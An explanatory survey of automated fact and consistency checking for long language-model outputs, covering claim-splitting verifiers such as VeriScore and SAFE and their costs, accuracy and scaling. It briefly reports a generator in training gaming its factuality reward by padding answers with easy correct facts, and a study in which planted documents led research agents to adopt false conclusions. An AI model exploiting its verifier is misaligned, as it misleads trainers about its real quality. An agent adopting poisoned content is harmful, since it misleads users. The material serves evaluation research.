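# Automated verification and consistency checking of long language model outputs

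## What there is to check in a long text

Automated verification uses computer programs to decide whether a text is right. The texts here come from language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, which now write research reports, stories, proofs and software far longer than most people have time to check. The checking programs are often language models as well.

Suppose a language model writes a 30-page report on a company. Page 2 says the company was founded in 2011, but page 25 says it was "in its third year" when it won a contract in 2019. Both can't be true, because a company founded in 2011 would have been in its eighth or ninth year by then. Finding this contradiction requires no knowledge of the company, but it does require comparing page 25 with page 2.

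The model that wrote the report is the *generator*. A *verifier* is any program, model or group of models that decides whether a text or part of it is right, even a short script that pulls out the years and subtracts them.

### Truth, support and consistency

A verifier can check the founding year on page 2 in three ways. A check of truth compares it with the world, to find out whether the company began in 2011. A check of support compares it with a source that the user supplied or the report cites, such as the company's annual report. A check of internal consistency compares it with the rest of the text, where page 25 contradicts it. A text is internally consistent if all its statements can be true together.

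*Siren's Song in the AI Ocean* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the false or unfounded statements that researchers call hallucinations, divides errors the same way. In one of its examples, a model summarises a message about a friend called Hill but renames him Lucas, which is a failure of support. In another, an answer introduces Adam Silver as commissioner of the NBA, the American basketball league, and a few sentences later calls him Stern, the name of a former commissioner, which is an inconsistency. A third answer gives the wrong mother for King Afonso II of Portugal, which is a factual error. *HAD* (2025), another classification, groups failures of support and consistency together because a verifier can find both without outside facts.

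A text can pass one of these checks and fail another. If the annual report misprints the year, a text that copies it faithfully is fully supported by its source but still wrong. In *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how easily this happens to deep research agents, programs that search for material and write it up as a report. For 100 research tasks, they planted documents supporting a false conclusion among the material the agents could retrieve. None of the reports adopted the false conclusion without a planted document, but an average of 54.7% did when there was one. Zhu and colleagues had kept only documents that five search-equipped models all classed as misleading, and three of those models also powered agents in the experiment. So a model could reject a falsehood when checking was its only task and then accept the same falsehood while writing a report.

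A claim can also be true but unsupported. *Deep FinResearch Bench* (2026), a test of AI-written investment research, describes a report that correctly put Synopsys's acquisition of Ansys at $35 billion but cited a web page that had never existed. In another example, the report says the UK competition authority closed an investigation of Amazon in February 2024, but the page it cites gives 3 November. Between 10% and 20% of claims were not adequately supported by their citations. *Cited but Not Verified* (2026), which covers research reports from 14 models, found that the links mostly open and lead to relevant pages, but that the accuracy of the cited claims is the weakest point for every provider.

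Confusing truth with support can ruin a measurement. Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, collected 900 short answers to questions that came with brief reference answers, and a human annotator marked which ones contained errors of fact. They then had language models do the same marking under two criteria:

- Support: an answer fails if it makes any claim that the reference does not establish.
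- Truth: an answer fails only if a claim contradicts the reference, or if a specific detail such as a date or a name is false.

Checking whether an answer is true and checking whether the reference supports it give different results when a correct answer includes a true extra detail. Suppose the question is when the company began, the reference is "2011", and the model answers "2011, in Leeds". If Leeds is right, the answer passes on truth and fails on support. In tests by Valjakka and colleagues, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 rejected 381 of the 499 answers that the human annotator had passed when given a support-style instruction. With a truth instruction it rejected only 76, but it missed 47 of the 401 real errors, up from 4. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 took the support instruction less literally, rejecting 84 good answers under it and 54 under the truth instruction. The tests used short answers from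 small models, so the exact rates may not carry over to long reports, but a long report has many more true extra details that a support check could reject.

Internal consistency is partly separate from whether claims are true or sourced. A report that dates a company's founding to 2011 throughout is consistent even if the company began in 2013. Two claims can also contradict each other even though each has a source. For example, an official register may put the company's incorporation in 2011 while a magazine dates it from its first product in 2016, and the report may follow the register on page 2 and the magazine on page 25. A perfect truth check of every claim would catch any contradiction about real things, since at least one of the two claims must be false. In practice, though, nobody can look up "then in its third year" without first working out which company and which year it refers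 to, and the search may well turn up the magazine's date. A consistency check can show that pages 2 and 25 contradict each other, but not which of them is wrong.

For fiction, consistency is often the only one of the three checks that applies. In *Lost in Stories*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) asked models for stories of 8,000 to 10,000 words and listed 19 types of consistency error. The list includes clashes of dates and of durations, which would cover the invented report. It also covers an example from a real output, in which a lady in Victorian London takes out an iPhone.

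### Terms

A *judge* is a language model prompted to score or compare texts, so it is one kind of verifier. If asked to rate the company report from 1 to 10, it may answer 8 without mentioning the founding year. Judges may score one text at a time, pick the better of two or rank several. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tests all three arrangements. A *reward model* also gives scores, but it is trained to do so, often on human preferences, and usually so that a generator can learn from the scores.

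A *claim* is a single statement from a text that can be true or false by itself, such as "The company began in 2011". The fragment "Then in its third year" becomes a claim once somebody rewrites it as "In 2019 the company was in its third year".

Models read and write in *tokens*, each about three quarters of an English word. At 500 words a page, the report is 15,000 words long, or about 20,000 tokens, with about 15,000 of them between page 2 and page 25. *Context* is everything outside a passage that bears on what it means or whether it is right, mainly the rest of the text, so the context of the phrase on page 25 includes page 2.

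The *context window* is the largest number of tokens that a model can process at once. The Qwen3 models trained by Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026) in *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* have a window of 32,768 tokens, which is enough for the report but not for a stack of its sources as well. A verifier with a window of 8,000 tokens could not process the two dates together.

The link between those two pages is a *long-range dependency*, which means that the correctness of one passage depends on another far away in the same text. *From Flat Facts to Sharp Hallucinations* (2026) notes that researchers often attribute self-contradiction to a model's failure to track these dependencies.

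*Factual precision* is the share of the claims in a text that the evidence supports. If a report makes 300 claims and the evidence supports 270, its factual precision is 90%. *Recall* is the share of the items a method should find or keep that it actually finds or keeps. If the other 30 claims are all wrong and a verifier flags 24 of them, its recall is 80%. If it also flags 16 correct claims, only 24 of its 40 flags are right, so the verifier's own precision is 60%.

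### Why programs do the checking

Long texts are expensive for people to check. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025) quotes a 2023 estimate of $4 for a person to verify the facts in one response, and long outputs contain many more facts. In the collection that Chen, Dong and colleagues assembled, the average text has about 9,250 tokens and the scientific surveys average nearly 29,000, whereas the texts in earlier tests of judges averaged under 500. They had experts annotate 640 research reports for about $2,260, or some $3.50 each, but grading a report as a whole takes far less work than judging every claim in it. Checking consistency adds more work, because any two claims might contradict each other and 300 claims form 44,850 pairs.

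There are also many texts to check. For *Lost in Stories*, GPT-5 wrote 1,990 stories averaging 9,050 words, or about 18 million words in total. Reading them once at 250 words a minute would take 1,200 hours, and Li and colleagues tested about twenty other systems. Even automated checkers are selective at this scale. In *CompareDR*, Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared 360 research reports from nine systems, using an evaluator that verified only claims that could affect the judgement. It looked first at the page the report cited and ran a limited search if it needed more information.

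Training probably multiplies the amount of checking more than anything else. In reinforcement learning, a generator writes several answers to each prompt, a verifier scores every answer, and the training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. In what Plesner and colleagues call smaller-scale experiments, a model wrote 8 answers to each of 120 prompts at every step for about 100 steps, so a single training run produced roughly 96,000 answers to grade.

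Checking each answer claim by claim multiplies the number of checks again. *RLAC* (2025) trained a small model to write eight-sentence biographies, which each contained about 34 claims before training. A method that verified every claim raised factual precision from 65% to 87%, but made 438,949 verifier calls to train on just 120 people. Training on a reward model's scores required none of those calls but reached only 72%. The paper's own method, which trains a second model to pick out claims that are likely to be wrong and verifies only those, reached 89% with 76,800 calls. For code, where the checks are test runs, a method that ran all the available tests made about 7.86 million runs.

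A generator in training also learns to exploit whatever the verifier doesn't measure. Factual precision is easy to exploit, because one correct sentence scores 100% and fifty correct sentences are much harder to write. Adding a reward for detail does not fix this. In early experiments by Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, a model asked "Who is Leon Wildes?" called him an immigration attorney and then listed correct facts about immigration law. The answer scored well on both precision and detail. They had to add a judge that compared each answer's overall quality with that of the untrained model's answer.

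### Units of cost

The costs in the cases below come in six units: model calls (one request and one reply), tokens read, searches, time, money and hours of expert work. These do not convert neatly into one another. Plesner and colleagues compared Claude Opus 4.6 as a verifier with Gemma 4 26B, a much cheaper model that anyone can download:

| Per answer graded | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemma 4 26B |
|---|---|---|
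| Model calls | 11.6 | 4.3 |
| Tokens, read and written | 21,321 | 5,514 |
| Price per 1,000 answers | $133.20 | $0.45 |

Opus used about four times the tokens and cost 296 times as much. For 96,000 answers, that would be nearly $12,800 against $43. Because of the price, Plesner and colleagues never trained a model on Opus's verdicts, so nobody knows how well such a model would have done. Among the verifiers they did train with, Gemma came on average within about one point of the best.

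Time can be the tighter limit. VeriScore, a program that checks claims against web search results, originally took about two minutes per response. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues had roughly 16,000 responses to score in one training run, which would take 22 days if the checks ran one after another. They rebuilt the program to run its steps in parallel on 32 graphics processors, which cut the time per response to under five seconds. In *JURY-RL* (2026), the slow part is Lean, a language for writing mathematical proofs that a computer can check, which initially adds about 200 seconds to each training step of 128 questions.

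Expert hours are the scarcest of the six, and even expert review does not guarantee a correct verdict. Zhang and colleagues point to hallucinations in medicine and law that specialists find hard to spot.

The cases that follow test whether a verifier that handles context less well than the generator can still catch the generator's errors. For the company report, the question is whether a verifier that cannot keep track of 30 pages could still find the conflict between page 2 and page 25.

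## SAFE and VeriScore: checking each claim against the web

A common way to check a long text is to split it into claims and look each one up. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) gave this method its usual form in *FActScore*. They had three models write biographies of 183 people. Annotators split each biography into "atomic facts", short statements that each contain one piece of information, and checked every fact against Wikipedia. The score is the share of facts that Wikipedia supports. ChatGPT scored 58.3%, and Perplexity, which could search the web, scored 71.5%.

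Whole sentences would have been too coarse a unit to check, because ChatGPT's sentences contained an average of 4.4 facts each, and 40% mixed supported facts with unsupported ones. Human checking is expensive, so Min and colleagues also built an automated version, which estimated a model's score with an error below 2%.

SAFE (Wei et al., 2024) replaced Wikipedia with Google Search, so it could handle subjects that have no single encyclopedia page. VeriScore (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) kept the web search but left out statements that no evidence could settle, such as opinions and advice. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) uses VeriScore, run with GPT-5, as its main measure of factuality.

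### From a paragraph to a score

Suppose the invented company from the previous section has the name Tarnbeck Robotics, and page 25 of the report on it contains this paragraph:

In 2019, when the company was in its third year and had 40 employees, it won a contract to supply the port of Hull. The contract was a windfall for such a young firm.

The first step is decomposition, in which a language model takes one sentence at a time and writes out the claims in it. The first sentence gives one claim and the second gives two. The third gives none under VeriScore's rules, because no source could confirm a comparison like that. SAFE would try to extract claims from it anyway. It also tends to split sentences too finely. Song and colleagues found that it had turned one statement about a museum into four overlapping claims, starting with "Longwood House is a place." All four then count towards the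 score. Three annotators compared the two programs' lists of claims and preferred VeriScore's in 334 of 360 judgements.

The next step is to decontextualise each claim. "It was then in its third year" is useless as a search query, so the model has to write "Tarnbeck Robotics was in its third year in 2019". SAFE makes a separate model call to rewrite each claim, and another to check whether it is relevant to the user's question. On five texts with 211 claims, the relevance check discarded 11% of the claims, and Song and colleagues judged that more than half of those were relevant.

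VeriScore splits and rewrites in a single call. In its original version, the model sees the sentence in question, up to three sentences before it, one after it and the user's question. The paragraph above never names the company, so the rewriting works only if the name appears in the question or just before the paragraph. (Cutting claims out of their text causes errors of its own, which the next case takes up.)

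The third step is the search. VeriScore sends each claim to Google unchanged and keeps the title, link and short extract of up to ten results, without opening the pages. SAFE has a model write the queries, five per claim by default.

Another model call then gives the verdict. A claim counts as supported only if the search results confirm every part of it and contradict none. If no result gives Tarnbeck's number of employees in 2019, the third claim is inconclusive. Annotators who checked 320 claims by hand found 176 supported, 135 inconclusive and nine contradicted. Because contradictions were rare, Song and colleagues merged the last two groups as "unsupported".

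An unsupported claim is therefore not necessarily false. Song and colleagues took 15 inconclusive claims and read the full web pages behind the search results. The pages confirmed one claim, and two others were too vague to check. Further searching found weak evidence against one of the remaining 12 and settled none of the others. One claim that failed in their tests was that Japanese people encountered tigers as stuffed animals before the Meiji era, which began in 1868. The search results didn't mention stuffed tigers and the era together, so a verifier reading short extracts had no evidence to judge the claim by.

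The last step is the score. Let C be the set of claims in a response r, and S(r) the number of them that the evidence supports. K is the number of claims expected of a good response, which Song and colleagues set to the median number that all the tested models produced for that kind of prompt. It ranged from 11 for ordinary chatbot conversations to 32 for prompts that ask for detailed facts. The formulas are:

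- Precision: P(r) = S(r) / |C|
- Recall: R(r) = S(r) / K, or 1 if S(r) is larger than K
- F1@K(r) = 2 × P(r) × R(r) / (P(r) + R(r)), or 0 if the evidence supports no claim

A model's VeriScore is its average F1@K over all the prompts of one kind.

If a press release confirms Tarnbeck's contract and a magazine article confirms the third year, the evidence supports two of the three claims, so precision is 67%. If K is 4, recall is 50% and F1@K is 57%. F1@K includes recall because precision alone is easy to exploit.

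Some papers calculate recall differently. *VERIFASTSCORE* (Rajendhran, Zadeh and colleagues, 2025), which describes a faster version of the program, divides the number of all claims by K, whether or not the evidence supports them. *FACTALIGN* (Huang and Chen, 2024), which describes a method for training models to be more factual, does the same. By this formula, the Tarnbeck paragraph has a recall of 75% and an F1@K of 71%. F1@K scores from different papers may therefore not be comparable.

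K is also only a count, so a model can reach it with minor facts and leave out the important ones. Jafari, Allan and Iyyer (2026), in *Beyond Precision*, instead list the facts a response ought to contain, weight them by importance and check which appear. They find that current models do much better on precision than on recall.

### How the work grows with length

Rajendhran and colleagues found that VeriScore makes 60 calls to check an average response, which has 14 sentences and yields 23 claims. It makes one extraction call per sentence, then one search and one verdict call per claim. The 60 calls took about 100 seconds, of which the searches took 21.

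The number of calls grows in proportion to the length of the response, since a response with twice as many sentences has about twice as many claims. The number of tokens read can grow much faster. To save money, Song and colleagues trained a small model to extract the claims. Each call gives this model the entire response, with markers around the one sentence it should work on. The model can use any part of the response to work out what a name refers to, but it rereads the whole response once per sentence.

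The extractor makes one call per sentence and reads the whole text in each call. For a text of n sentences with t tokens each, that is n calls of n × t tokens, or n² × t tokens in total, so doubling the number of sentences quadruples the reading. Responses in VeriScore's own data average about 300 tokens, so for a response of 14 sentences the extractor reads about 14 × 300 = 4,200 tokens. For a text 100 times longer, with 1,400 sentences and 30,000 tokens, it reads 1,400 × 30,000 = 42 million tokens.

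| | One response | A text 100 times longer |
|---|---|---|
| Length in tokens | 300 | 30,000 |
| Extraction calls | 14 | 1,400 |
| Searches | 23 | 2,300 |
| Verdict calls | 23 | 2,300 |
| Tokens read in extraction, whole text each time | 4,200 | 42,000,000 |
| Tokens read in extraction, five sentences each time | 1,500 | 150,000 |
| Tokens of search results | about 4,000 | about 400,000 |

The figures in the right-hand column are calculated rather than measured. Song and colleagues capped the responses in their benchmark at 1,024 tokens, and the token counts leave out the instructions that accompany every call. The extractor reads about as much text as the search results contain when the response is short, but would read about 100 times as much as they contain for the long response.

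The original version of VeriScore uses a window of about five sentences, which avoids the quadratic growth but means it can't use anything outside the window. If page 25 refers to a business only as "the company" and its name last appeared on page 23, VeriScore searches Google for the claim without the company's name.

When two prompts begin with the same text, a system can avoid rereading the shared part by caching its calculations and reusing them. VeriScore's markers sit inside the text and move with each call, so two successive prompts match only up to the earlier marker. On average, this shared part covers about half the text, which leaves roughly 21 million tokens to process.

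The model would process far fewer tokens if the prompt gave the full text first, without markers, and repeated the sentence of interest at the end. It would process the 30,000 tokens of text once and then about 21 new ones per call, or some 60,000 in total. This layout would require retraining the extractor. Model providers also usually charge for stored text, though at a reduced rate. At a tenth of the normal price, 42 million stored tokens would cost as much as 4.2 million ordinary ones.

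The time and cost of the other steps grow only in proportion to the text's length. If the calls still ran one after another at the same speed, the long text would take nearly three hours. Its 2,300 searches would cost less than $2 at the price Rajendhran and colleagues give. The model calls can cost much more. Song and colleagues spent $1,038, or about $2.60 per response, to evaluate 400 responses with the original version, which used OpenAI's large models of 2024.

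### How often the verdicts are right

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, tested three of these verifiers against human judgments. Three annotators with full internet access judged each of the 786 facts in 18 biographies written by three models, and their majority vote served as the right answer.

One of the verifiers was their own, BAFE, which first compares each fact with a Wikipedia page. If the page doesn't support the fact, BAFE rewrites it to stand alone, runs a single Google search and judges it again from the top five results.

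| | Agreement with annotators | Cost per response | Minutes per response |
|---|---|---|---|
| BAFE | 89.3% | $0.07 | 7.2 |
| SAFE | 84.5% | $0.49 | 28.7 |
| FActScore | 70.0% | $0.02 | 0.7 |

FActScore is cheap but relies on a single Wikipedia page. If a biography of the actor Lanny Flaherty states that Taylor Hackford directed *The Devil's Advocate*, FActScore rejects the statement because Flaherty's page doesn't mention this. SAFE searched at least five times as often as BAFE and did worse. For example, SAFE rejected the fact that the film *City of God* received four Academy Award nominations. Its searches kept returning the same extract, "75 wins & 50 nominations", which covers awards of every kind. BAFE found a result that gave the right number.

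BAFE's lead may be smaller on other material. The test used only 18 texts, all biographies of people from a list that Min and colleagues had restricted to those with Wikipedia pages. This restriction favors a verifier that starts with Wikipedia.

Even 89% agreement leaves many wrong verdicts. In another experiment by Zhao and colleagues, GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, wrote biographies with roughly 60 facts each. At this level of agreement, BAFE would misjudge about six facts per biography. Each biography probably contained between three and six errors, going by the precision figures below. A reader who used BAFE to find the errors in one biography might therefore see as many mistaken verdicts as real errors, depending on which kind of mistake BAFE makes more often. Averages over hundreds of texts are more reliable, because wrongly accepted and wrongly rejected claims partly cancel out.

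Verifiers also seem to differ more on unsupported claims than on supported ones. Huang and Chen replaced SAFE's Google searches with a stored copy of Wikipedia to save money. Their counts correlated with SAFE's at 0.93 for supported claims and 0.82 for unsupported ones.

### Do longer answers contain a larger share of errors?

Min and colleagues noticed in 2023 that facts near the end of a biography were less often correct than facts near the beginning. They suggested that this happens because models put widely repeated facts such as nationality first and because early errors lead to later ones. Zhao and colleagues set out to test such explanations with BAFE as the verifier.

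GPT-4o's factual precision fell when it was asked for longer texts. It wrote biographies of the same 183 people at requested lengths from 100 to 500 words, with the rest of the prompt unchanged. Precision was about 94.5% at 100 words, 92.2% at 200 and 90.5% at 500. The share of wrong claims therefore rose from 5.5% to 9.5%, so if the number of claims grows in proportion to the number of words, a biography five times as long has more than eight times as many errors. For 140 subjects other than people, such as the Hendra virus, precision fell from 98.1% to 96.9%.

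One possible cause is that earlier errors lead to later ones. Zhao and colleagues wrote each biography as a series of zeros and ones, with 1 for an unsupported fact, and measured how far errors clustered together. The measure is the autocorrelation at distance k:

r(k) = Σ (x(t) − m) × (x(t+k) − m) / Σ (x(t) − m)²

Here x(t) is the value for fact number t, and m is the average of the series. A result of 0 means that an error at one position gives no information about the fact k positions later. The result was about 0.1 for neighbouring facts and close to zero at greater distances. In another test, GPT-4o continued from openings with planted errors, such as 14 July 1943 instead of 13 July 1942 for Harrison Ford's date of birth. Precision after the first sentence was 91.17% with the planted errors and 90.79% without them.

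Another possibility is that a long text is harder to continue correctly. In a test of this, GPT-4o wrote a section on a person's early life, at various lengths, and then a 200-word section on the person's career. Precision, measured only on the career section, was 92.50% after about 100 words on early life and 92.26% after about 400. When the first section was about personal life instead, precision rose slightly as that section grew.

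Alternatively, the model may run out of facts it knows well. To test this, the experiment had GPT-4o write either 400 words on a single topic, such as early life, or 200 words on each of two topics. Both conditions covered the same topics in equal amounts overall, but the first required more depth on each. Precision was lower in the single-topic condition for every pair of topics, by 2.25 to 2.86 points. For early life and career, it was 86.02% in the single-topic condition and 88.27% in the two-topic condition.

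Zhao and colleagues concluded that the main cause is the model running out of reliable facts. A 100-word answer can be limited to the facts the model is most likely to get right, but a 500-word answer has to include details it is more likely to get wrong. In one of their examples, a 200-word biography of an Indian judge gives 2009 as the year he became chief justice of a state high court, while the 100-word version gives February 2010.

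The reasoning is sound as far as it goes, but all its precision figures come from the same verifier, BAFE. The obscure facts that a model adds in a longer text are the least likely to appear on a Wikipedia page or in five search results, and BAFE counts any fact it can't confirm as an error. So some of the decline, and some of the difference between the one-topic and two-topic conditions, could come from BAFE itself. Zhao and colleagues list thin coverage of specialised subjects among BAFE's limits. They also ran the length experiment only on GPT-4o.

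### Evidence from 2026

*Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026) is the closest thing to a repeat on newer models, but it tracked errors by their position in a response instead of varying the requested length. In three families of openly available models, Qwen3, OLMo-3 and Llama, the share of unsupported claims rose from the start of a response to its end. For the largest Qwen3 model, it rose from 11% to about 28% on one set of prompts.

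Chakrabarti also argues that bigger models are less reliable, because this rise is larger for them relative to where they start. On the same prompts, the relative rise was 153% for the largest Qwen3 model and 14% for the smallest. But the smallest started at 63% unsupported and ended near 72%, so it was far less accurate throughout and had less room to get worse. The largest model's rise was 17 percentage points, slightly less than the 19 points for a model about a twentieth of its size. The decline within a response looks real, but the claim about size depends heavily on measuring the rise in relative terms.

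The two papers also disagree less than it seems about whether errors lead to more errors. For a Qwen3 model with 8 billion parameters, Chakrabarti found that a claim was unsupported about 29% of the time after a supported claim and about 50% of the time after an unsupported one. The difference, about 0.21, is roughly the autocorrelation between neighbouring claims. Zhao and colleagues had measured 0.18 for a Llama model of the same size. They called the effect weak because such values are small, and short-term because it vanished between claims that were further apart.

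Chakrabarti thinks an error in a response leads to more errors later in it. In an experiment on six models, a stronger model also scored each model's possible next tokens, and the program lowered the probability of tokens on which the two models disagreed unusually strongly. Unsupported claims in the rest of the response fell by 35% to 74%. The experiment held the average disagreement fixed so that the improvement would not come simply from moving closer to the stronger model. But the stronger model still influenced the choice of words, so the result is weaker evidence about chains of errors than it first appears.

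Amit, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth*, avoided unreliable verifiers by testing more than 50 models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, on tasks where a program can compute the one right answer. In one task, the model replaces each letter of a DNA sequence with its complement, swapping A with T and C with G. They added or corrected errors in the models' own earlier output, then had the models write the next letter again. More errors in the earlier text made the next letter less likely to be right, and the share of errors in the whole text mattered about twice as much as the share in the last ten letters. Length also reduced accuracy somewhat, regardless of errors, but 95% of that reduction came within the first 67 letters.

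A model that is swapping letters can't run out of well-known facts, so exhaustion can't explain those results. They don't overturn the results on biographies, since following a rule hundreds of times is a different task from recalling facts about someone's life. But Zhao and colleagues planted errors only in the first sentence of texts that were otherwise about 90% right, whereas Amit and colleagues varied the share of errors across the whole text. Exhaustion may explain most of the decline in a mostly accurate biography, while errors may start to cause more errors once a text has many of them.

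In *HalluHard* (2026), error rates rose in the later turns of long conversations on tasks that required citations, but fell on coding tasks. Between 3% and 20% of the wrong references from the first turn reappeared later. For reports and biographies, at least, a verifier that samples only the opening pages will probably overestimate the accuracy of the whole.

### Contradictions between supported claims

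Checking each claim against the web could miss the contradiction between pages 2 and 25 of the Tarnbeck report. If the official register supports the claim on page 2 and the magazine article supports the one on page 25, the factual precision of the pair is 100%.

No call in the pipeline is asked to compare the two claims. Each verdict call reads one claim and the search results for that claim. The trained extractor receives both pages, but its task is to list the claims made in a single sentence. The score adds up the separate verdicts, so it would be the same if the two claims came from reports on different companies.

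Min and colleagues explicitly assume that the pieces of information in the source do not conflict with one another. If that holds, two claims that the source supports can't contradict each other either. Wikipedia mostly satisfies this assumption, though they found an article that credited a film producer with one award in a table and several in the text. The web as a whole is much less consistent.

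VeriScore has a partial safeguard. It marks a claim as unsupported if the search for it returns both confirming and contradicting results, which happened with seven of the 320 claims that the annotators checked. For Tarnbeck, the safeguard would apply only if Google returned both the register and the magazine for the same query. Even then, the output would show only that a claim on page 25 lacks support, with no reference to page 2.

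VeriScore finds almost nothing to check in fiction. When Song and colleagues ran it on stories by GPT-4, it found 0.03 verifiable claims per sentence, or about one in a story of average length. This low count is correct, since stories make hardly any claims about the real world, but it means that VeriScore would not check for anachronisms, such as an iPhone in a story set in Victorian times.

Comparing every pair of claims could catch such contradictions, but the 2,300 claims in the long text above form more than 2.6 million pairs. Later cases describe ways to compare fewer pairs.

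## VeriFastScore and ElementCheck: checking claims without cutting them out of the text

VeriScore judges each claim without the text it came from, so the claim has to include everything needed to check it. A missing company name is easy to notice, but claims can also lose or change their meaning in less obvious ways.

### What claims lose in the splitting

A claim cut out of its text can lose a qualifier, a phrase that limits when or how far the claim holds. *TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) gives the example of a sentence that puts France's population at 64.5 million as of 2026, excluding its overseas departments. RefChecker, a program that breaks text into triples of subject, relation and object, turns part of this into "France has population of 64.5 million". A source that includes the overseas departments gives a higher number, so a verifier might reject a correct sentence. VeriScore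 keeps the date and the exclusion in one claim, but then a wrong year makes the whole claim fail.

Small words can also change a claim's meaning. *Retromorphic Testing with Hierarchical Verification for Hallucination Detection in RAG* (2026), which checks answers against retrieved documents, requires its splitting step to preserve negations, quantities, time markers and words such as "may".

Splitting can also change what a sentence means. In an example from Rajendhran and colleagues, a response included a warning that unpredictable weather in a rainforest can bring sudden rainstorms. VeriScore extracted the claim "Navigating a rainforest can lead to sudden rainstorms" and marked it as unsupported. *DecMetrics* (Huang, 2025) describes how splitting can instead hide an error. If a biography gives the wrong birth date for the actor Lanny Flaherty and the splitting model writes down the right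 one, the verifier approves a claim that isn't in the biography.

Splitting a text too finely can lead to wrong verdicts even when every piece is accurate. Suppose a passage passes only if all its pieces pass, and the verifier wrongly rejects 2% of true claims. If the errors are independent, a true passage split into 8 pieces passes 85% of the time, but one split into 23 passes only 63%. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (Magomere, Kochkina and colleagues, 2026) compared splitting methods on six test sets and scored the final verdicts by macro-F1, which averages the F1 scores for supported and unsupported texts. FActScore's method produced an average of 22.9 claims per text and scored 65.5%. A method that produced only 1.7 claims scored about 66%. VeriScore's method produced 8.3 and scored 69.8%, and the paper's own trained splitter produced 8.1 and scored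 71.8%.

Good splitting models make few of these mistakes. In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs*, Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) checked 410 extracted claims and found that 13 (about 3%) still needed their context. One more was unfaithful to the response, and the extraction had missed three claims.

Liu and colleagues had two language models judge the claims that three programs extracted from 200 long answers by GPT-4:

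| | Faithful to the text | Understandable alone |
|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 91–93% | 91–92% |
| VeriScore | 96–97% | 97–98% |
| TriQua | 98–99% | 94–95% |

TriQua, the researchers' own program, keeps each qualifier as a separate label attached to a triple, so a verifier can reject the year in a claim about population and still accept the population figure. VeriScore's claims were easier to understand on their own, partly because VeriScore sometimes added details that weren't in the text. The two judges agreed only moderately about finer categories of error, so the small differences may not mean much.

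An error rate of 3% would affect about 70 of the 2,300 claims in the 30,000-token text from the previous section. The true number could be higher, because these measurements come from short texts, where the name that "the company" refers to is usually only a few sentences away.

Splitting a text into claims, even perfectly, discards the relations between them. In *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts*, Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025) built misleading stories by rearranging true statements. The stories fooled both verifiers that check one fact at a time and language models that judged the text as a whole. A verifier that sees the whole text may therefore still miss how its claims relate.

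### When splitting helps

Researchers have disagreed about whether splitting improves verdicts at all. Akhter, Ruggeri and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification*, argue that the answer depends on which evidence accompanies each piece. They took 399 complex rumours that had spread on Twitter during five news events and split them into 1,169 sub-claims. Annotators marked whether each sub-claim was true and highlighted the sentences in news articles that settled it. A language model, Qwen3-14B, then judged the rumours that had a definite answer, with different help each time:

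| What the model received | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| The whole rumour and all its evidence | 0.564 |
| Sub-claims with correct verdicts, all the evidence repeated for each | 0.587 |
| Sub-claims with correct verdicts, each with its own evidence | 0.627 |
| Sub-claims without verdicts, all the evidence repeated for each | 0.581 |
| Sub-claims without verdicts, each with its own evidence | 0.549 |

Splitting claims clearly helped only when each sub-claim had both its own evidence and a correct verdict. When the same evidence was repeated for each sub-claim, the gain was too small to be reliable. On a larger collection of claims from several fields, giving the model unlabelled sub-claims with repeated evidence lowered the score from 0.755 to 0.688.

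In practice, a verifier has to judge the sub-claims itself, and its verdicts can be wrong. When Qwen3-14B did this on a smaller test set, the score was about 0.60 with separate evidence and 0.43 with repeated evidence. Wrong verdicts lowered the score much more when the evidence for all the sub-claims was mixed together.

Splitting may be unnecessary for short claims that already have evidence attached. Liu and colleagues tested this with two large models, and judging each claim whole gave the best results with both, at 86.2% and 87.6% F1. The best splitting method reached 85.9% and 83.5%. It was more likely to reject true claims, since it rejected the whole claim if it rejected any piece. This test involved no searching, though, and a search engine may find better evidence for a narrow claim than for a complicated one.

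### VeriFastScore: one prompt for the whole response

VeriFastScore, the faster program by Rajendhran and colleagues, searches Google for each sentence of the response, unedited, and keeps up to ten extracts per sentence. It then puts the response and all the extracts into one prompt. An average response has about 186 extracts, totalling roughly 4,000 tokens. In a single pass, the model lists all the checkable claims and marks each one as supported or unsupported, without a separate splitting step.

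VeriFastScore's single call replaces the 37 model calls that VeriScore makes to extract and judge the claims in an average response. The model also has the full text as input while it writes each claim. In a response about James Joyce's story "Araby", VeriScore extracted "The riverbank symbolizes the protagonist's current position", which doesn't identify the story. VeriFastScore's version of the claim included the story's name.

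The searches still lack context, however. The program sends the sentence about Tarnbeck's third year to Google with "the company" in it, because it searches before working out what the words refer to. A search for another sentence that names Tarnbeck may find the missing evidence, and the model can use it because all the extracts are in the same prompt. Only 17% of the web addresses found by VeriScore's searches also appeared in VeriFastScore's, but about 60% of claims had at least one address in common.

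The model is Llama 3.1 8B, a small model that anyone can download. Rajendhran and colleagues ran VeriScore on about 8,900 responses and trained the model to reproduce the resulting lists of claims and verdicts. In the first stage of training, the evidence came from searches for individual claims. The second stage mixed in evidence from searches for whole sentences, the kind the model receives in actual use.

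On new responses, VeriFastScore found the same claim and gave the same verdict for 66% of VeriScore's claims, gave a different verdict for 18%, and missed 15%. Its scores for individual responses had a correlation of 0.80 with VeriScore's. The correlation rose to 0.94 when the researchers compared 12 language models by their average scores over 100 prompts, because many of the errors on single responses cancelled out. VeriFastScore is therefore better suited to ranking models than to finding the mistakes in one report.

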